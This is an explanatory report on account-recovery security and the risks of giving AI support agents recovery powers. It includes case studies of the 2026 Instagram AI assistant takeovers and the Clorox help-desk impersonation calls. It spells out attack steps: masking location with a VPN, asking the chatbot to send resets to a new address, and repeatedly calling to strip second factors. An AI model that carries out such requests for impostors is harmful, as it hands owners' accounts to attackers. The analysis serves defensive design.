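# Which Account Recovery Powers Conversational Agents Should Never Hold

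## How account recovery works and why attackers choose it

Account recovery is how someone who can no longer log in regains access to an account. Online services need it because people forget passwords, lose phones and drop old email addresses. The service gives control of the account to whoever passes its checks. This attracts impostors, who can take over someone else's account without breaking any software or knowing the password. Difficult requests have usually gone to call-centre workers and help-desk staff. Companies now also give them to language models that talk with customers and can change their accounts, and must decide which recovery actions the models may take.

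### One recovery from start to finish

Suppose a woman has forgotten the password to her account at an online shop. Normally, the shop's software checks her password and a second factor, which is further proof such as a code from an app on her phone. Services call this multi-factor or two-factor authentication. This time, she clicks "forgot password" and types her username.

The software may assess the request at this point. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen et al., 2024) describes how some services compare the browser and internet address behind a request with those of earlier logins and calculate a risk score from the difference. The service lets a low-scoring request through, adds a step such as a question about the account if the score is moderate, and may stop the process if it is high. Of five large services that already used such checks at login, the paper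 found that Google, LinkedIn and Amazon also used them at recovery.

Next the shop sends a one-time code, a short secret that works only once, to an address on file, meaning an email address or phone number she had already linked to the account. She opens her mailbox, copies the code into the shop's page and chooses a new password. The shop has checked only that someone has the code. It relies on her email provider to check that the person is her, and it cannot see how well the provider does this. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) explains that this assumes the mailbox is at least as secure as every account that relies on it for resets.

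A user who has reset her password must still pass the second factor. If her phone works, she can use it to sign in. NIST, the US standards agency, would not call this account recovery, because she could still prove her identity by another method, but everyday usage is looser. If she has lost the phone, she needs a backup code she saved earlier or help from a person.

Many websites tell users who have lost their second factor to contact support. In *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered a second factor and found this advice on 491, making it the most common documented remedy, ahead of backup codes on 451. The researchers then opened accounts on 71 sites, waited a week and asked for access without the second factor. Where no automatic route existed, they wrote to support with a story about a lost backpack. They regained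 37 accounts. For 26 of those, access to the mailbox was enough, and four sites let them in at the first request with no questions. The researchers gave up on 13 sites that asked for identity papers or other sensitive documents. The accounts were their own, and were new and nearly empty, so sites might have been stricter about valuable ones. Still, most of the successful requests would have worked for anyone with the password and access to the mailbox.

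### Why recovery is weaker than login

A login can require the strongest proof of identity the owner has. Recovery is for people who have lost that proof, so it has to accept something else, which an impostor may also be able to produce. In *Account Recovery (v3)*, an article for the digital-identity association IDPro, Saxe (2021) says that recovery must "meet or exceed" the security of the normal login. Practice falls well short of that standard. Of the sites that Amft and colleagues surveyed, 179 accepted a hardware token (a small physical device) at login, and none offered one for recovery.

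A service can make recovery slow and awkward because people rarely need it, and NIST accepts long waits for that reason. But recovery arrangements also deteriorate when nobody uses them. Owners change phone numbers and forget which address they gave, so Saxe wants services to check regularly that customers can still use the contact details on file. Companies neglect the procedure too, and none of the 71 sites had a recovery process that exactly matched its published instructions.

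An owner who has lost both password and phone is left mostly with knowledge, much of it old or public. Security questions are the classic test of that knowledge. Bursztein and Caron (2015), both then at Google, reported in *New Research* on hundreds of millions of the company's security questions and answers. An attacker who guessed "pizza" as an English-speaking user's favourite food would be right 19.7% of the time, while 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their own answers when they needed them. Asking two questions does not solve the problem. If a service asked for city of birth and father's middle name, an attacker with ten guesses would succeed 1% of the time, but only 59% of owners would remember both answers. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), the academic paper on the same data, found such questions far less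 secure than passwords that users choose.

Those figures are eleven years old, and Google had already demoted the questions to a last resort by then. But the same weakness remains when support staff ask for similar facts, such as a home address or the date the account was opened. Saxe points out that data breaches have made much of this information too public to serve as proof.

A completed recovery can let an intruder choose a new password, register a new phone and remove the old one, locking the owner out. If the account is a mailbox, the intruder can also get into every other account that sends its reset codes there. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of web authentication, that from an attacker's perspective there is "no distinction between authentication and recovery". A sensible attacker will therefore use whichever is easier.

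### An account is as secure as its easiest way in

Saxe describes an online portal through which his family held shares. Each year he needed its tax forms and could not remember the password, but the recovery page let him in after he entered his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. It did not make him set a new password, and the account holder got no notice. Any relative who knew those two facts could have entered the account, however long the password was.

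Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, turn the point into arithmetic. They rate each proof low, medium or high: a password is low, a code by text message medium, a physical security key high. Where a service demands several proofs together, the combination takes the highest rating among them, since an attacker has to defeat the hardest. Where a service accepts any one of several routes, the account takes the lowest rating, since the attacker picks. Take an owner who logs in with a password and a security key, and who has also registered a recovery email with a low rating:

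min( max(low, high), low ) = min(high, low) = low

On this scale the security key adds nothing.

In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka applied the method to settings reported by 94 Google users. No account scored high and most scored low, mainly because of the recovery email. The low scores are partly due to the researchers rating every mailbox low because they could not inspect any of them. A well-protected mailbox would deserve a higher rating. Their Apple model leaves out recovery through customer service, which Apple offers, because they could not easily model or rate it. In the formula, this route would be another term inside the outer minimum, and its rating would depend on how hard it is to persuade whoever answers.

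Closing the weak routes would hurt owners. Ten of the 94 Google users could lose their accounts by losing a single thing, and so could 17 of the 91 Apple users in the same study; in all but one case the thing was their main phone. Saxe calls the trade-off an "iron triangle" of "Privacy, Access Continuity, and Security", where access continuity means that the owner can keep getting in. A service that improves one of these weakens another. The share portal provided access continuity but gave up privacy and security. Saxe's bank demands strong proof online but lets him turn up at a branch with government identification, which provides security and continuity but sacrifices privacy because the bank knows exactly who he is. Reddit, which he thinks balances all three, offers backup codes, and a user who loses the codes, the password and the devices loses the account for good. The triangle leaves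 out cost, although a branch is plainly more expensive to run than a web form.

A delay can make account recovery more secure with fairly little inconvenience. In one set-up that Büttner and colleagues tested at Google, a user on a familiar browser who had verified a phone could register a new email address, but Google waited 48 hours before sending the reset message there. In the meantime, it warned the account's owner, who could stop the process. Genuine owners have to wait two days to recover their accounts, but the delay gives them time to see the warnings and stop an impostor.

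### What a support agent is

A support agent is a language model that talks with customers and can call tools that act on their accounts. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, the tools it can use and its written instructions. Simple chatbots, which answer questions without running the task, are not agents. A chatbot may give a customer the wrong directions to the "forgot password" link, but it cannot give someone else access to her account.

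*Aegis* (2026), a paper on the security of AI voice agents, prints the instructions for a sample IT-support agent. The model has functions to check an employee's email address and security answer, reset a password, update the phone number and email address on record, install software, and run system commands. The instructions tell the model to use these functions when employees ask for help and add, "Do not refuse or redirect them to other channels." That line would suit a help desk that wants to pass fewer calls to its staff, but it also forbids the most natural response to a suspicious caller, which is to refuse the request or send the caller elsewhere.

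Each tool also has permissions that the conversation doesn't show. When the model calls the function that updates a phone number, the function accesses the company's records under an identity with its own rights. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, warns against tools that use one highly privileged identity with access to every user's files, and recommends that a tool act with the rights of the particular user. (The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks ranks excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.) OWASP's recommendation is awkward to follow in account recovery because the person in the conversation has not logged in, so the tool can't act with that person's rights and must get its privileges elsewhere. The account's security then depends on which checks stand between the model's call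 and the change to the account.

### Starting an action and approving it

A recovery power is the ability to change who can get into an account, or to help someone pass the checks protecting it. Examples include resetting a password, changing the address on file, and reading out a date of birth to a caller who will need it for the next question. The power to change the address on file was at issue in the 2026 takeovers of Instagram accounts.

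An agent may be able to start a recovery action, which means asking a system to begin it. Approving the action means deciding that the requester has proved ownership, or waiving that proof. Suppose an impostor persuades an agent to send a reset code to the address on file. The real owner gets a puzzling email, and the impostor gains nothing that the public "forgot password" page would not have given. If the impostor instead persuades the agent to send the code to a new address, the impostor can enter it correctly and the software will record a successful check. The agent approved the recovery when it accepted the new address, because the check proved only that the impostor controls that address.

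Saxe sets a similar limit on human go-betweens, such as a manager who vouches for an employee. The manager may have a recovery token sent to the employee but should not carry it. For language models, OWASP wants the system behind the tool, rather than the model, to decide whether to allow an action.

Which kind of power an agent has depends on what the software enforces, not on the tool's name. In the *Aegis* sample, the password-reset function takes a session token, presumably issued by the identity check. If the software refuses any reset without a valid token for that account, the model can only start resets. If the software accepts whatever the model passes along, the model approves them, even if its instructions tell it to verify callers first.

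### Why people and models can be talked round

Letting someone approve recovery requests is risky if a stranger can sway their judgement. Social engineering means getting access by deceiving or persuading whoever can grant it, and *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) names authority, urgency, commitment and social proof as the psychological principles behind it. A caller to a help desk might claim to be a director, say their flight boards in ten minutes, use a small favour already granted to make the next one harder to refuse, or say that the employee's colleague did the same last week. Support staff are also there to help, and many callers who report a lost phone really have lost one. An employee who turns away an honest customer hears about it at once, while the harm from approving an attacker's request comes later and falls on somebody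 else.

Language models have a further weakness in how they process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from its developer's instructions and any outside text together, with no security boundary inside the prompt between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model should treat only as data, such as a hidden line in a CV that tells a recruiting model to approve the candidate. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by making the software keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, though training and careful marking of outside text can make attacks harder.

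An impostor at a support desk may not need the trick, because a support agent's job is to act on what customers write. An honest customer and a thief can both write, "I have lost my phone and can't open my old email." A more capable model may catch more inconsistencies in a story, as an experienced employee would, but neither can tell from the words alone who is typing. David C therefore advises designers to judge the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit that damage with safeguards outside the model. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

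## Changing an email address: Instagram's AI assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, impostors took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool to send a password reset to an email address they had just typed in. Meta, which owns Instagram, switched the tool off and blamed a bug elsewhere in its software. Several security writers instead blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. The dispute matters to other companies because they would have to withhold the power from their own chatbots if no bug fix could make it safe.

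### From launch to shutdown

In December 2025, Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It released the assistant widely on March 19, 2026. In its launch post, Meta (2026) promised to resolve account problems "from start to finish", with replies typically in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords, update profile settings and manage privacy controls, at first on Facebook and "in the future, on Instagram". Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing a user's contact information.

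Most of this was for people who had already logged in. The launch post also mentioned a smaller rollout to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with "select cases in the US and Canada". These users had not yet proved their identity, and the attackers got in by this route. Meta wrote in the same post that people would keep making the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but did not mention account recovery.

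The first break-ins probably happened on April 17, the date given in Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which the company sent to affected users on June 12. On May 31, instructions and a video of the method began to circulate on the messaging service Telegram, according to reporter Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026). Meta discovered the flaw the same day, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company turned the tool off, cancelled the reset links the tool had issued, and made users of potentially affected accounts authenticate again.

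Some intruders wanted publicity and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora also temporarily lost its account, as the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Others wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and the hackers told their Telegram followers that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the dormant Obama White House account but disputed that they had used this method.

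It is less clear when the attacks stopped. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Next Web. But Koebler (2026), in *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, a set of extracts from the 404 Media report, recorded that hackers on several channels had just said it no longer worked. Meta's letter of June 5 still lists the repair of the faulty check as something to do before relaunching the tool, so by "fixed" Stone probably meant that Meta had switched the tool off. The later complaints may have come from owners who were slow to notice a theft, or whom Meta had locked out while securing their accounts. Sellers of stolen usernames also had a reason to claim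 they could still get more. This evidence does not rule out the possibility that attackers had a second way into accounts.

### How the attack worked

The impostor first found out roughly where the account's owner lived, then used a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else, to appear to be in the same area. This kept Instagram's security systems from flagging the request, as the security company Malwarebytes explained in *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). The impostor then began an ordinary password reset, chose to chat with the support assistant, gave it the username, and asked it to use a new email address. A message arrived at that address, the impostor chose a new password, and the owner's old one stopped working.

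The descriptions differ on one step. In the hackers' video, as Krebs described it, the assistant linked the new address to the account and sent it a one-time code. In its letter, Meta describes a reset link sent to an address that had no connection with the account, and does not mention any change to the address on file. Changing an account's contact details is a different power from only choosing where a single reset message goes, but the two are about equally useful to an impostor, because whoever gets into the account can then try to change the contact details.

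### Controlling an address and owning an account

A correct one-time code shows that someone can read messages at the address that received it. To conclude that this person owns the account, the service needs a further premise:

1. The requester controls this address.
2. The account's owner controls this address.
3. So the requester is probably the owner.

Entering a code sent to an email address shows that the requester can read mail there. If the address was already on file, the service also has reason to believe it belongs to the account holder, because someone with access to the account provided it before the request. The service has no such reason for an address the requester just typed into the chat, so a code sent there shows only that the requester controls that address.

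A bank would make the same mistake if it mailed a replacement card to any address a caller gave, then treated having the card as proof that the caller owned the account.

The request's apparent location was weak evidence of ownership, since an impostor could live near the owner or use a VPN to appear to. Malwarebytes notes that lists of account owners' home cities are available online. So the impostor controlled both the email address and the apparent location, and the system apparently required nothing that the owner had set up beforehand.

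Meta's system failed to compare the new email address with the one that belonged to the account. It should have done so and rejected the request if they differed. A computer can make this comparison the same way every time, without judging the caller's story. Like any emailed reset, the process would still have depended on the security of the owner's mailbox.

### How many accounts, and for how long

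Meta told the attorney general of Maine in a filing that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of whom lived in Maine (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*). Two New York Times reporters then obtained internal documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached, and more than 3,500 had their usernames taken and changed (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*).

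The figure of 20,225 people notified is better read as a maximum, although Whittaker writes that Meta notified "at least" that many. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counts a user if someone reset the password through the tool, the account had no second factor, and an unauthorised person had likely got in. Meta calls its Nebraska figure, 37, an upper bound because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The national filings presumably use the same definition, so the same caution applies to the 20,225.

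That leaves about 14,000 affected accounts that Meta did not consider breached. The internal documents, as the Times reported them, do not explain the difference. On some accounts, an impostor may have reset the password and then been asked for a second factor; on others, perhaps nobody used the link. Owners in the first group would have kept the intruder out, but their old passwords would no longer have worked.

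Spread evenly over the 44 days from April 17 to May 31, the totals come to about 770 affected accounts, 460 possible breaches and 80 changed usernames a day. The real pace was probably uneven, because the method reached a wide audience only on the last day. If most of the thefts came at the end, Meta caught the problem fairly quickly once it became large, but if they came steadily, it missed hundreds of takeovers a day for six weeks. Its notices give only totals, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

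The figures from the two states also suggest that the problem went well beyond the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants and 67 of the counted users. The same rate nationwide would give fewer than 7,000 users. This estimate is rough because hackers chose many of their targets for their usernames, but such a wide spread fits poorly with Meta's description of the tool in March as serving "select cases in the US and Canada".

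Reports of when the abuse began also conflict. Tangermann (2026), relaying 404 Media in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reported that hackers on Telegram said the flaw was several months old. Malwarebytes also wrote of "the past few months". According to the Times article, hackers found the bug in May, but a photo caption on the same page dates the discovery to March. The best available date is April 17, the earliest break-in that Meta identified, because only Meta can search its records of resets. The bug could still be older, and a small group could have known about it before using it widely. The method became public on May 31, which explains why the first news reports made the attack look as if it had happened over a single weekend.

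### Accounts with a second factor

Several early reports overstated the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* stated that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a security blog post, made the same claim in its headline. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication.

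Meta and the hackers who released the video were better placed to know, and both contradict them. Meta told the attorneys general that an impostor who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said that their method failed on every account that had it. Their agreement is good evidence because Meta had an interest in making the damage look small, while the hackers had an interest in boasting. Meta's count of victims is not further evidence, because it excludes accounts with a second factor by definition.

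The confusion probably arose because services often email a code as a second factor, so a viewer who watches a hacker receive one may conclude that the hacker has beaten two-factor authentication. In this attack, the code or link replaced the password. If the owner had set up a second factor, the login page still required it. Krebs judged that even a code by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would likely have blocked the intruder. This protection depended on the assistant being unable to remove the second factor.

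### What went wrong

Meta says ordinary software failed. The company wrote to the attorneys general that the tool "functioned as intended", but that "a bug in a separate code path" meant the system did not properly check whether the requester's email address matched the one on the account. Stone told the Times that some internal checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Meta's critics focus on the power it gave the chatbot. 404 Media said the case showed an extreme risk in handing technical support to AI, especially because victims said they could not reach a human. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in his blog post *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that Meta had given a chatbot "the ability to fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". Krebs quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared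 such chatbots to human support staff, saying that both tend to be helpful and can be tricked.

Meta's version of events carries weight because the company knows its own code and was writing to law-enforcement officials. But Meta also sells AI products to businesses, which gave it a reason to clear the AI. The critics worked mainly from videos and screenshots, which don't show whether a check behind the chat failed or never existed. Both sides agree on the central fact that an impostor supplied a new address and nothing stopped the reset from going there.

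Goldin's explanation, that the attackers persuaded the assistant, fits the evidence least well. In the video that 404 Media described, the attacker's request was a few short sentences containing a username, an email address and a promise to send the code. The attacker did not claim authority, invent a deadline or argue with a refusal. The attackers did lie, usually by saying that someone had hacked them or that they had lost their old address, but in a screenshot that Whittaker reproduced, the chat opens with "I've been hacked", which is what any honest victim would write. If Meta had replaced the assistant with a web form that asked for a username and an email address, and had connected it to the same faulty software, the impostor would have filled it in and received the link. Nobody needed to persuade the model, so the case provides little evidence of how easily someone could have. Researchers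 have tested that separately, with models that could have refused.

The impostor gave the instruction in the customer's part of the chat, and it concerned exactly the kind of task the tool existed to perform. Prompt injection usually involves an instruction hidden in a document that the model is supposed to treat as data, and Willison thought this attack hardly counted. Malwarebytes cites The CyberSec Guru for a later attack in which hackers ran a modified copy of the Instagram app and sent the assistant prompts with hidden characters. If that worked, it would be prompt injection in the usual sense, but the report rests on a single blog that also got the second factor wrong.

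Even a successful injection would have needed the same gap in Instagram's checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on the software that connects models to tools, assumes that an attacker can make the model request anything, including a change to the account that receives a company's payments, and examines whether the surrounding software carries out the request. Instagram's check was either missing or failed, so the request went through.

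SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* and Malwarebytes both call the assistant a "confused deputy", a security term that dates from the 1980s. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf, because the program cannot tell which of its authorities applies. Here, the tool could issue resets for a great many accounts, and it used that authority for a person in the chat who had no rights over any of them. The paper adds that attacks on AI agents usually arrive inside a document, an email or the output of another tool. The Instagram attackers asked the assistant directly, so their attack is closer to the original confused deputy problem than to a typical attack on an AI agent.

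Meta's claim that the tool functioned as intended may be true without excusing the design, because a confused deputy can work exactly as designed. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) also accepts that the assistant behaved as designed, and presents the takeovers as an example of what other companies should expect.

The missing check was the immediate cause. With it in place, the system would have rejected an unknown address however the impostor worded the request. Meta could also have prevented the takeovers by making the tool unable to pass on an address from the chat, so that it could only request a reset to the address already on the account. Instead, Meta let the requester name the destination and relied on one check, in a different part of the system, to catch wrong addresses. That check failed for at least six weeks. A tester with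 a dummy account could have found the fault by asking for a reset to an address that was not on file.

The chatbot's own contribution is harder to judge. The Next Web gives human support staff too much credit in asserting that they would have verified the requester before making such a change, since Amft and colleagues often regained accounts with little more than access to a mailbox. An employee using the same faulty system could also have sent the link. The assistant probably added speed and volume. It answered in seconds, at any hour, and there was no employee handling the requests who might have become suspicious when so many people with desirable usernames reported losing their email in the same week.

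### Whether a working check makes the power safe

Meta promised to correct the comparison before relaunching the tool, so that the system would check any address against existing account information before starting a reset. It would then be reasonably safe to let the assistant start resets, because the message could only go to an address on file and an impostor would gain nothing by talking to the assistant.

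Meta's repair requires the email address a user gives to match the one already on the account. A new address never matches the old one, so this check would refuse every change of address for someone who is locked out, rather than make it safe for the assistant to carry out such changes. It therefore takes away the power that the impostors used, but from honest customers too. SecurityWeek describes the assistant as a tool for, among other things, linking a new email address to an account. Owners who have lost their old mailbox need that most, and a comparison with the old address cannot help them.

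To help that owner, a company needs proof that existed before she asked for help and does not depend on the lost address, such as a phone that is still logged in or a backup code she had saved. If she has neither, the company could fall back on a warning and a delay, as Google did in one set-up, but the delay does not protect an owner who never sees the warning.

Asking for a different kind of proof does not always solve the problem. In December 2025, Meta added an optional selfie video to its recovery methods. According to Malwarebytes, when Instagram demanded stronger proof, attackers apparently made fake videos of the owners from their Instagram photos. Meta's letter does not mention this, and Malwarebytes does not give its source, so it may have happened rarely or not at all. The weakness is still plausible because, although a face can link a person to an account, an impostor can use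 the photos on an Instagram account to forge a video of its owner.

The risk is smaller for a customer who has already logged in, because the login is proof of identity that predates the request. Meta's product page refers to this situation when it lists changing contact information under privacy and settings. But a thief who picks up an unlocked phone is also logged in, and could change the address to turn ten minutes of access into permanent control. Asking for the second factor again and sending a notice to the old address would guard against this without involving the model in the decision.

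### What Meta kept running, and the 30% claim

Meta's response was narrower than some coverage suggested. Whittaker wrote that the company had disabled the AI chatbot. The internal documents Isaac and Tan saw record a decision "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". The letter to Nebraska calls the disabled tool High Touch Support. These are probably two names for the same recovery chat for people locked out of Instagram, while the assistant for logged-in users kept running. Meta also told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

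Meta has not given a public date for the relaunch, and it is unclear whether the Instagram chat has returned. In September 2026, the *Customer support* page still offered logged-out users help with account access in selected US and Canadian cases, without distinguishing Facebook from Instagram. All the damage figures come from Meta's own filings and documents, not from a regulator's investigation.

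Defending the technology, Meta told the Times that its automated "agents" had raised the number of users who recovered hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in 2025. The claim goes back to the December 2025 post, where Meta made the weaker claim that it had increased "the relative success rate of hacked account recovery" by more than 30%. A relative increase of 30% could mean a rise from 50% of attempts to 65%, or from 10% to 13%, and Meta did not publish the starting rate. In the post, Meta credited a redesigned recovery process, with better warnings, better recognition of familiar devices, clearer guidance and the selfie video. Meta had used AI to update that process, but the support assistant was still in testing on Facebook. The improvement came before the March launch, so it is not evidence of what the assistant achieved on Instagram.

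Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, according to a passage from The CyberSec Guru that Krebs quoted, and a better process spares many owners that wait. But the success rate measures how many people get into an account, and Meta has not explained how it separates owners from impostors in that count. If it does not, an impostor who recovers someone else's account raises the rate. The success rate should be read alongside the share of completed recoveries that gave an account to the wrong person, which Meta has not published.

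## Resetting passwords and second factors: the Clorox help desk, 2023

The Instagram impostors failed against accounts with a second factor because the assistant could not remove it. A help desk for a company's employees can usually remove one, since employees lose phones and still have to work. In a lawsuit, the bleach maker Clorox alleges that its help desk removed second factors several times on August 11, 2023, for a caller who never proved who he was. Cognizant, an IT contractor, had run the desk since 2013. No language model took part, so the case shows how people used a power that companies are now considering giving to conversational agents.

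### What is established and what Clorox alleges

In August 2023, Clorox told US regulators that it had taken systems offline after an intrusion. The company went back to processing orders by hand, its products ran short in shops, and it reported 6% lower sales volume over the following six months, according to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

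The account of the phone calls comes only from Clorox. Its complaint, filed in a California state court in July 2025, includes partial transcripts of three recorded conversations. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist with no part in the case, said in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts. In its public statement, Cognizant disputes the blame but does not give a different version of the calls.

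The caller's identity is also uncertain. Many reports blame Scattered Spider, a loose criminal group known for impersonating employees on the phone, but SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* notes that nobody has confirmed the link.

### The written procedure

Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying who was asking. From January 2023, the procedure had three parts, which Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) sets out:

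1. Send the caller to MyID, a Clorox tool with which employees verified themselves and reset their own passwords.
2. If MyID was unavailable, ask for the name of the caller's manager and the caller's MyID username before resetting the password.
3. After the reset, email both the employee and the manager.

Clorox's help-desk manager met Cognizant's team leaders every week. In February 2023, according to CSO Online's *Clorox sues Cognizant for $380M over alleged helpdesk failures in cyberattack*, one team leader confirmed that the staff had been trained on the new procedure with the words "Educated the team".

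The second step was weak even when followed as written, because an impostor can often find a manager's name on a networking site and usernames tend to follow a pattern. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI, CISA and their British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, updated in July 2025, describes the group collecting usernames and personal details from social media, business websites and leaked databases before it calls. This made the emails in the third step important, especially the manager's copy, since an impostor with a new password might already be reading the employee's mail.

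### The calls of August 11

The caller first asked for a new password to one employee's Okta account, a single login for many company applications. The worker asked the caller to connect to Clorox's VPN, a protected link into the company's network, but the caller had no password for that either. According to the complaint, the worker agreed to reset both and read out a new password.

Next the caller said the employee's Microsoft second factor was not working because it was on an old phone. After a short hold, the worker reset that too, and the caller said the sign-in worked.

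The caller phoned back the same day and had the Microsoft second factor reset again. In a third call, a worker reset the Okta credentials again and then changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes by text.

With this access, the intruder looked around Clorox's network, picked out a second employee, who worked in IT security, and called the help desk posing as that person. Anderson (2025) reports in *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its “service desk” vendor* that the caller got a new password and resets of both the Okta and Microsoft second factors, and that the approach worked on more than one Cognizant worker. The second employee's account had privileged access to the network.

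Press accounts differ on the number of calls. The Record describes three for the first employee and two for the second, while CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* reports three calls over two days. The lower figure may be a count of the transcripts. CPO Magazine also says the intruder deployed ransomware, which Clorox has never confirmed.

If the complaint is right, the workers skipped every step of the procedure. They did not send the caller to MyID, ask for a manager's name or username, or email anyone afterwards. The closest thing to an identity check was a worker asking the caller to connect to the VPN, which a real employee might have been able to do. When the caller could not, the worker treated it as a second problem to fix.

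### Why resetting the second factor is worse

Companies require a second factor because they expect passwords to leak. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider sometimes buys employees' logins on criminal marketplaces. An impostor who has bought a password gains little from a password reset, because only the second factor is still missing. A worker who resets the second factor lets the impostor in.

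Resetting a second factor usually removes the registered phone or key from the account and lets the next person who signs in register another. If an impostor signs in first and registers their own phone, the system will require a code that only the impostor can supply, which locks out the real employee. A stronger second factor does not protect an account if the help desk will remove it for anyone who asks, just as a security key adds nothing to an account with a weak recovery email.

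A second-factor reset can also be more useful to an impostor than a password reset. Many employers let staff who have forgotten a password choose a new one after passing a second factor, so someone who controls that factor can get a password without speaking to anybody. A password alone, however, should not be enough to replace the second factor. This makes the change of phone number in the third call especially serious. If a self-service page had accepted codes by text message, the impostor could have used it to reset the password repeatedly without the help desk.

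Some companies undo this advantage by letting anyone with a password register a new second factor, which makes even a password reset unsafe. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025), a report from Okta's threat researchers, describes impostors who had been calling help desks since August 2025 and asking only for a password reset. They then registered their own second factor and changed the employee's bank details in payroll software.

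### How repeated calls help an impostor

The caller to the Clorox help desk did not need to plan the whole attack in advance. Whenever the login required something else, the caller could phone again and ask for that requirement to be removed. A request such as "my second factor isn't working" also sounds more natural from someone who has just received a new password, because that is the next problem a real employee would have.

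A refused call can still help an attacker. The FBI and CISA describe how the group first calls to learn what steps a help desk requires for a reset, then calls employees and help desks to collect the details needed, and only then asks for the reset. A worker who follows the rules and says, "I can't do that without your manager's name," still tells the impostor what to find out.

An impostor who calls back may also reach a different worker. If one worker in ten would skip the checks and each call reaches a worker at random, an impostor who calls seven times has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of reaching at least one who would skip them. The odds at Clorox were evidently much better for the impostor.

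The help desk could have noticed the repeated requests. It is unusual for an employee to need a second factor reset twice in one day, and more unusual for a new phone number to follow a reset. But each worker seems to have treated each call as a new problem. Security software may not help, because resets by support staff are authorised. *Vishing*, a 2026 article on phone fraud from the Center for Internet Security, says such resets are less likely to trigger an automated alert than an attacker's direct actions, and that few organisations have introduced extra verification for voice attacks. A limit on resets per account would have caught the second request, whatever the caller said.

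### The losses and the lawsuit

Clorox claims it lost about $380 million. It spent more than $49 million of that on repairing the damage, and the rest, about $330 million, is business it lost while it could not ship products. The company has also reported $100 million in insurance recoveries, so if the $380 million is the figure before insurance, its net loss would be closer to $280 million.

Clorox attributes some of this to Cognizant's response to the intrusion as well as to the calls. Clorox says it detected the intruder within three hours. It alleges that Cognizant then took more than an hour to reinstall a security tool, a job that should have taken 15 minutes, and supplied incorrect lists of internet addresses, which delayed containment by eight hours. A court would have to separate the cost of the resets from the cost of a slow response.

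Cognizant responded that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* quotes Jeff DeMarrais, Cognizant's chief communications officer, calling Clorox's own security system "inept".

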